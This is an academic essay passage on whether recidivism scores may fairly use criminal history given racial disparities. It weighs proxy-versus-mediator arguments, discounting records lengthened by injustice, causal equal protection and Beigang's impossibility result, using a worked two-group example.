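People who defend an input to a sentencing decision usually argue that it predicts reoffending, that the defendant chose it, or that it bears on how much blame the defendant deserves. Prediction alone is not enough to justify an input, since race is correlated with rearrest and hardly anyone thinks courts should use race. *Sentencing, by the Numbers* (Starr 2014), a newspaper opinion piece by a law professor, describes a case in which Georgia claimed it could revoke a man's probation because his recent job loss made him more likely to commit a crime. In 1983 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim as little more than "punishing a person for his poverty".

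If a score may use only inputs that reflect a person's choices, it must exclude a parent's time in jail and the neighborhood where the defendant grew up. If inputs must also bear on blame, it must exclude even more. Skeem and Lowenkamp point out that someone who did not finish high school is no more to blame for a crime than someone who did, although the first person is more likely to reoffend. An input can also raise the score while lowering blame. Youth increases a defendant's score, but courts often treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence.

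Prior offenses do well on all three grounds. They are among the best predictors, the defendant committed them, and most people think a repeat offender deserves more blame. Starr therefore calls criminal history "a legitimate criterion" and suggests basing scores on past and present conduct, perhaps with other factors that defendants control. In a longer article, *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), Starr objects only to demographic, socioeconomic, family and neighborhood inputs, and argues that these add little accuracy. The article also describes John Monahan's stricter view that sentencing courts should consider only risk factors that also bear on blame, meaning past and present crimes.

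Eric Holder (2014), then US attorney general, drew a similar line in a speech to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. He warned against basing sentences on education, socioeconomic background or neighborhood, but listed "the defendant's history of criminal conduct" among the proper grounds. But his reasons do not fully support a recidivism score. He objected to factors a person cannot change, and nobody can change an old conviction. He also said that sentences should not depend on the possibility of a future crime, which is what the score estimates. Holder accepted the record as part of what the defendant had done. He supported risk assessment mainly for parole and for programs that prepare prisoners for release.

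The argument from blame is also open to doubt, because most defendants have already served a sentence for each earlier conviction. Skeem and Lowenkamp favor a compromise in which blame sets a range, say five to nine years, and risk determines the sentence within it, say eight years for someone at high risk. A long record can then count twice, by raising both the range and the score. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, rejects predictive punishment altogether, arguing that it conflicts with negative retributivism, the view that nobody should receive more punishment than they deserve.

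### Proxy or mediator

Harcourt (2015), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, rejects the use of criminal history, the one input that Starr and Holder accept. He argues that risk has been reduced to prior criminal history, which "has become a proxy for race". He expects risk scores to worsen the racial imbalance in prisons, although many reformers hope the scores will help reduce prison populations. He also expects a "ratchet effect", in which people in the higher-risk categories suffer further harm to their jobs, education and family lives.

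Skeem and Lowenkamp's reply, that the record is a mediator and not a proxy, depends on what "proxy" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several meanings, and they give different answers for the two-group example:

| A trait is a proxy for group membership if | Is the prior-offense count a proxy in the example? |
|---|---|
| it is strongly correlated with membership | Only weakly: 71% of people with three or more priors are in group B, but half of group B has fewer |
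| it predicts only because of that correlation | No: it predicts reoffending equally well within each group |
| past injustice explains why it picks out the people it does | Yes, to the extent that injustice lengthened group B's records |
| someone uses it in order to select people by group | No, if the court only wants a forecast |

If a proxy must have no predictive power of its own, Skeem and Lowenkamp are right that criminal history is not a proxy for race. Harcourt's complaint is more persuasive as a claim about why Black defendants have longer records, which Skeem and Lowenkamp's data cannot refute, so both sides can be right.

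Calling the record a mediator may even strengthen the complaint, because if race affects rearrest through the record, a score that uses the record passes the effects of racial inequality on to the sentence. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that people could see a tool as unfair even if it measured risk perfectly. Their statistics show that the pathway exists, but whether a court may act on it is a moral question.

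In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim ask designers to decide whether each causal pathway from race to the outcome is a legitimate basis for prediction. If it is, the pathway should make the score differ between groups by as much as it makes the real outcome differ; otherwise, it should not make the score differ at all. American discrimination law makes a similar distinction when it lets an employer defend a test that disadvantages one group if the employer can show that the business needs it.

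Suppose that in the two-group example, group membership affects reoffending only through the record. If that pathway is legitimate, average scores should differ by 15 points, as the base rates do, and the calibrated score meets this requirement. Otherwise, average scores should be equal. Plečko and Bareinboim's rule leads to predictive parity when every pathway is legitimate, and to statistical parity, where each score is equally common in both groups, when none is. Neither case yields ProPublica's criterion. A court could also accept only some differences, for example by allowing those that come from prior offenses but not those that come from unemployment.

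### The record as the person's own

The best argument for holding the record fixed is that people are responsible for their offenses, which often have victims. Inequality makes offending more likely but not inevitable, and the 200 members of group B with clean records may have grown up under the same conditions as the rest of the group. A court that excused the other members' offenses as products of those conditions would treat them as less responsible for their conduct than members of group A, which many of them might find insulting.

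A related argument is that people can foresee the penalty. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen holds that citizens must be able to anticipate which variables the authorities will use to predict lawbreaking, and to act intentionally to avoid them. A criminal record meets this condition better than almost any other input, since most people know that a conviction will count against them next time. But Jorgensen also objects to treating unchosen properties and signs of distributive injustice as evidence of lawbreaking. Using a long record as evidence may be open to this objection if the record is partly a sign of disadvantage.

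Discounting accurate records would also lead courts to label more people who go on to reoffend as low-risk, and many of their victims would be in the disadvantaged group.

On this view, the court did not wrong any of the 300 unmatched people on the basis of their group, since it gave members of group A with such records the same label. The 90 who will not reoffend can complain that the label was wrong, but so can 60 people in group A. If injustice explains why group B has so many people with long records, the remedy is better housing, schools and jobs, not a change to the score.

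This argument justifies sentences based on blame better than sentences based on prediction. The court is adding a year because 70% of people with such a record reoffend, not because the defendant deserves more punishment for three old offenses. A person can be fully responsible for the old offenses and still object to a longer sentence for a risk that other people's injustice helped to create, especially if the conditions behind that risk have not changed.

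### Discounting records that injustice lengthened

Hellman's idea of compounding injustice provides the simplest reason for a discount. Someone who deals with victims of an injustice has a moral reason not to carry it into other parts of the victims' lives, although other reasons may outweigh it. A court that adds a year because of a record that segregation helped to lengthen carries that injustice forward. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022), in *Proceed with Caution*, add that nobody can judge which cases are alike without considering background injustice. On their view, two people with three priors each may differ in a way that matters if only one grew up near good schools and steady work.

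Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think the compounding argument applies too broadly. They imagine two systems for sending out police patrols. One uses historical data to predict where crime will occur. The other responds to reports of violent crime by searching footage from cameras spread evenly across the city. Both send more patrols to neighborhoods that injustice has made more dangerous, so both compound that injustice, but the camera system seems less unfair.

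Their explanation is that video footage would still be good evidence in a just society, whereas old crime data would lose much of its value if segregation and disinvestment had never concentrated crime in certain places. They therefore propose asking whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. If it would not, authorities should be more cautious about using it to punish people but have an additional reason to use it to help them. For instance, a neighborhood's crime history would be a better reason to install street lights than to stop and search residents.

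Loi and colleagues doubt that criminal history passes this test, because people who have offended may remain under the same unjust pressures. They expect the accuracy of tools like COMPAS to depend on patterns that would probably disappear in a just society. Their conclusion seems too quick. In the two-group example, people with three priors also have a 70% risk in group A, which did not suffer the injustice. In the federal data, the PCRA strongly predicts rearrest among both white and Black people. The federal evidence is not conclusive, since white people with long records may have suffered other injustices, such as those connected with poverty.

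A medical case that Loi and colleagues discuss may be a better guide. Poor access to healthy food and preventive care makes diabetes more common in some communities, and diabetes makes a certain drug less effective. They accept that doctors may use diabetes to predict how well the drug will work, because the biological link would remain in a just world even if fewer people had the disease. Prior offenses may be similar. If injustice affects how many people have long records but not what a long record predicts, the count passes their test.

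In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that designers should improve a model's performance for disadvantaged groups unless the loss to advantaged groups is disproportionate. They think a shortfall in performance matters less if it is an innocent statistical artifact, such as infra-marginality, and more if past injustice caused it or if a powerful institution such as the state relies on the model.

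These considerations conflict in the two-group example. The unequal error rates come from infra-marginality, but injustice helped produce the underlying difference in records, and the state uses the score. However, Lazar and Stone's principle concerns avoidable shortfalls, and the score separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders equally well in both groups. The principle might require the court to seek better information about group B, but it gives no clear reason to discount accurate records. Lazar and Stone also warn that designers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. If they are right, legislators should write any discount into the sentencing rules instead of leaving designers to build it into the score.

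### Causal equal protection

The strongest argument for a discount comes from Di Bello and colleagues, who propose a principle called causal equal protection. It says that a person's race, gender, class or other socially salient trait should not give them a higher risk of a wrong classification. To apply it to a trial, we imagine an innocent defendant, change the defendant's race along with everything that race influences, and ask whether the chance of conviction changes:

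Pr(convicted | do(Black), do(innocent)) = Pr(convicted | do(white), do(innocent))

Here "do" means we set a value ourselves, instead of selecting people who already have it. Without the "do", the equation would require equal false-positive rates.

The "do" makes a large difference in the two-group example. Suppose that group membership influences people's records and that nothing else links the two. We take a random person, place them in group B, and stipulate that they will not reoffend. Because this stipulation about the future does not change their past, they have a 50% chance of having three or more priors and getting the high-risk label. In group A the chance is 20%. This 30-point gap is larger than the 21-point gap between the actual false-positive rates because real non-reoffenders tend to have shorter records than the rest of their group.

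Causal equal protection allows race to influence convictions in some ways. If discrimination in hiring pushes more members of a group into crime, fingerprint evidence will lead to more convictions in that group, but only because more of its members are guilty. Di Bello and colleagues call fingerprints diagnostic evidence, since the crime caused them. A violent childhood is predictive evidence, since it came before the crime and may have contributed to it. A trial that relies on predictive evidence violates the principle if race influences that evidence and nothing offsets the influence, whether or not the influence was unjust. For example, Di Bello and colleagues would object to using low income as evidence of guilt even if a group had lower incomes because its members preferred a modest life.

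The principle was written for criminal trials, and whether it applies elsewhere was left open. It is hard to apply to recidivism scores because a crime that has not happened cannot have left evidence such as fingerprints. All the evidence in a recidivism score is predictive, so the principle would object to every input that race influences, including age if one racial group dies younger than another.

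Still, a court might not have to discard these inputs, because the principle allows it to offset the influence of race. Di Bello and colleagues consider a city where segregation makes Black people more likely to live near crime scenes, and therefore more likely to be seen there when they are innocent. To correct for this, they would give eyewitness testimony less weight against Black defendants. In the two-group example, the corresponding correction is to give group B's records less weight.

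The size of the discount depends on what records the members of group B would otherwise have had. Suppose that everyone would keep the same rank, from shortest record to longest, in either group. The top 20% of group A have three or more priors, compared with the top 50% of group B. The 300 people in group B between those two points would therefore have had only one or two priors in group A. This is the same number that matching left out, although matching picked its 300 at random. A full discount would give these people the low-risk label. If injustice explains only half of the difference, the court might do this for 150 of them. The table assumes a 70% risk for everyone with three or more priors:

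| Discount on group B's records | People labeled high risk (A / B) | False-positive rate (A / B) | False-negative rate (A / B) | Low-risk people who reoffend (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 / 500 | 9.4% / 30.6% | 61.1% / 31.4% | 27.5% / 32.0% |
| Half | 200 / 350 | 9.4% / 21.4% | 61.1% / 52.0% | 27.5% / 40.8% |
| Full | 200 / 200 | 9.4% / 12.2% | 61.1% / 72.5% | 27.5% / 46.3% |

The full discount spares 90 people a needless penalty, but it also gives the low-risk label to 210 people who will reoffend. The discount treats members of the two groups with equal records differently, which would invite the same constitutional challenge as any other race-specific rule. A uniform rule, such as ignoring old convictions, would avoid that problem, but it would also help some members of group A and would remove less of the gap.

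### Beigang's second theorem

With the full discount, 20% of each group gets the high-risk label, so a person's chance of getting it no longer depends on their group. But the score now meets neither side's fairness standard in the COMPAS dispute. Error rates differ between the groups, and although the high-risk label is equally reliable in both, people with the low-risk label reoffend much more often in group B.

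Beigang, who proposed matching to reconcile the two sides, has also proved that this kind of failure is general. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. In realistic circumstances, any predictor that meets this requirement violates both equalized odds and predictive parity.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that membership makes reoffending more common in group B, and that nothing else links membership to the traits behind the score. A score that membership does not influence must then be equally common in both groups, so the same share of each group gets the high-risk label. The theorem follows in two steps:

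- **Predictive parity fails.** If each label were equally reliable in both groups, and equally common in both, the groups would have the same base rate. But their base rates are 36% and 51%.
- **Equalized odds fails.** Suppose reoffenders had the same chance of the high-risk label in both groups, and so did non-reoffenders. Group B has more reoffenders, so the label would be more common there unless reoffenders and non-reoffenders were equally likely to get it. In that case the label would be useless.

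Beigang concludes that we must give up one of four plausible assumptions about fairness. For recidivism scores, the weakest is probably that group membership must not influence a prediction in any way, since this would rule out even an accurate forecast based on a person's own conduct.

The theorem is a problem for anyone who uses ProPublica's figures to argue for a discount. Unequal error rates and the causal influence of race are separate complaints, and a court that fully addresses the influence of race will still have unequal error rates. In the example, the two groups' error rates for non-reoffenders are closer than before, but group B's reoffenders now get the low-risk label more often than group A's, reversing the original pattern.

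### Can race be separated from the record?

Matching and discounting both assume that we can imagine changing a person's race while keeping the rest of the person recognizable. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann dispute this. In their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, an algorithm predicts who will succeed as a programmer without data on anyone's sex. It learns that math majors do well. But society steers men toward math and women away from it, so being likely to study math is arguably part of what it means to be male in that society. If so, an algorithm that uses a person's major is not blind to sex.

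The same reasoning applies to race if social subordination and heavy police supervision are part of what it means to be Black in the United States. Suppose an auditor pairs a Black man and a white man, both 25 with four priors, and says they differ only in race. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, this description makes no sense because the circumstances that produced the Black man's priors are part of his race. Holding the record fixed therefore removes part of the racial difference the audit was meant to study.

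The Encyclopedia distinguishes a strong and a modest version of this objection. The strong version is that a fairness measure cannot show whether a score is fair to real racial groups if it defines race by a label in the data. The modest version is only that such a measure depends on a disputed theory of race, which its users have to defend. The modest version is hard to reject, but the strong version seems to go too far, since a label in the data was enough to show that COMPAS had different error rates for Black and white defendants.

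Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can study discrimination by changing the signals of race instead of race itself. For example, they could give judges identical case files under names that suggest different races. If the sentences differed, the signal would have caused the difference, and nobody would have to imagine the same defendant with another race. This is a good defense of experiments on judges or employers, but it does little to settle the dispute about the record. COMPAS has no input for race, so changing the name on a file would not change the score, and the test could not show whether it is fair for the score to use the prior offenses in the file.

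The objection also affects the argument for a discount, which depends on what would have happened if a defendant had belonged to another race. Di Bello and colleagues only sketch a reply. They suggest representing race by the strength of the causal links in a model, such as the link between a person's circumstances and their chance of committing a crime, instead of by a separate variable that can be switched. Loi and colleagues avoid changing anyone's race by imagining a world without a particular injustice, such as redlining (the denial of loans and services to certain neighborhoods).

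A critic could answer that redlining has affected so much of society that we cannot imagine removing it and leaving the rest unchanged. Loi and colleagues think this objection would make it impossible to judge any cause separately from injustice, even though we can be confident that a camera would work in a just society. They ask only for reasonable confidence based on evidence and causal theory. It is much harder to be confident about how many offenses a particular person would have committed in a just society.

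Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view therefore does not settle how a court should label the 300 people left out of the match. If group B stands for a real racial group, their long records may be part of what distinguishes the group's position in society, so a finding about the 700 people who remain cannot show that the score is fair to the group. But the full discount assumed that 300 members of group B would have had shorter records in group A, and on the same view it is impossible to say that. The court would have to justify giving the label to 500 members of group B and only 200 members of group A without relying on either calculation.
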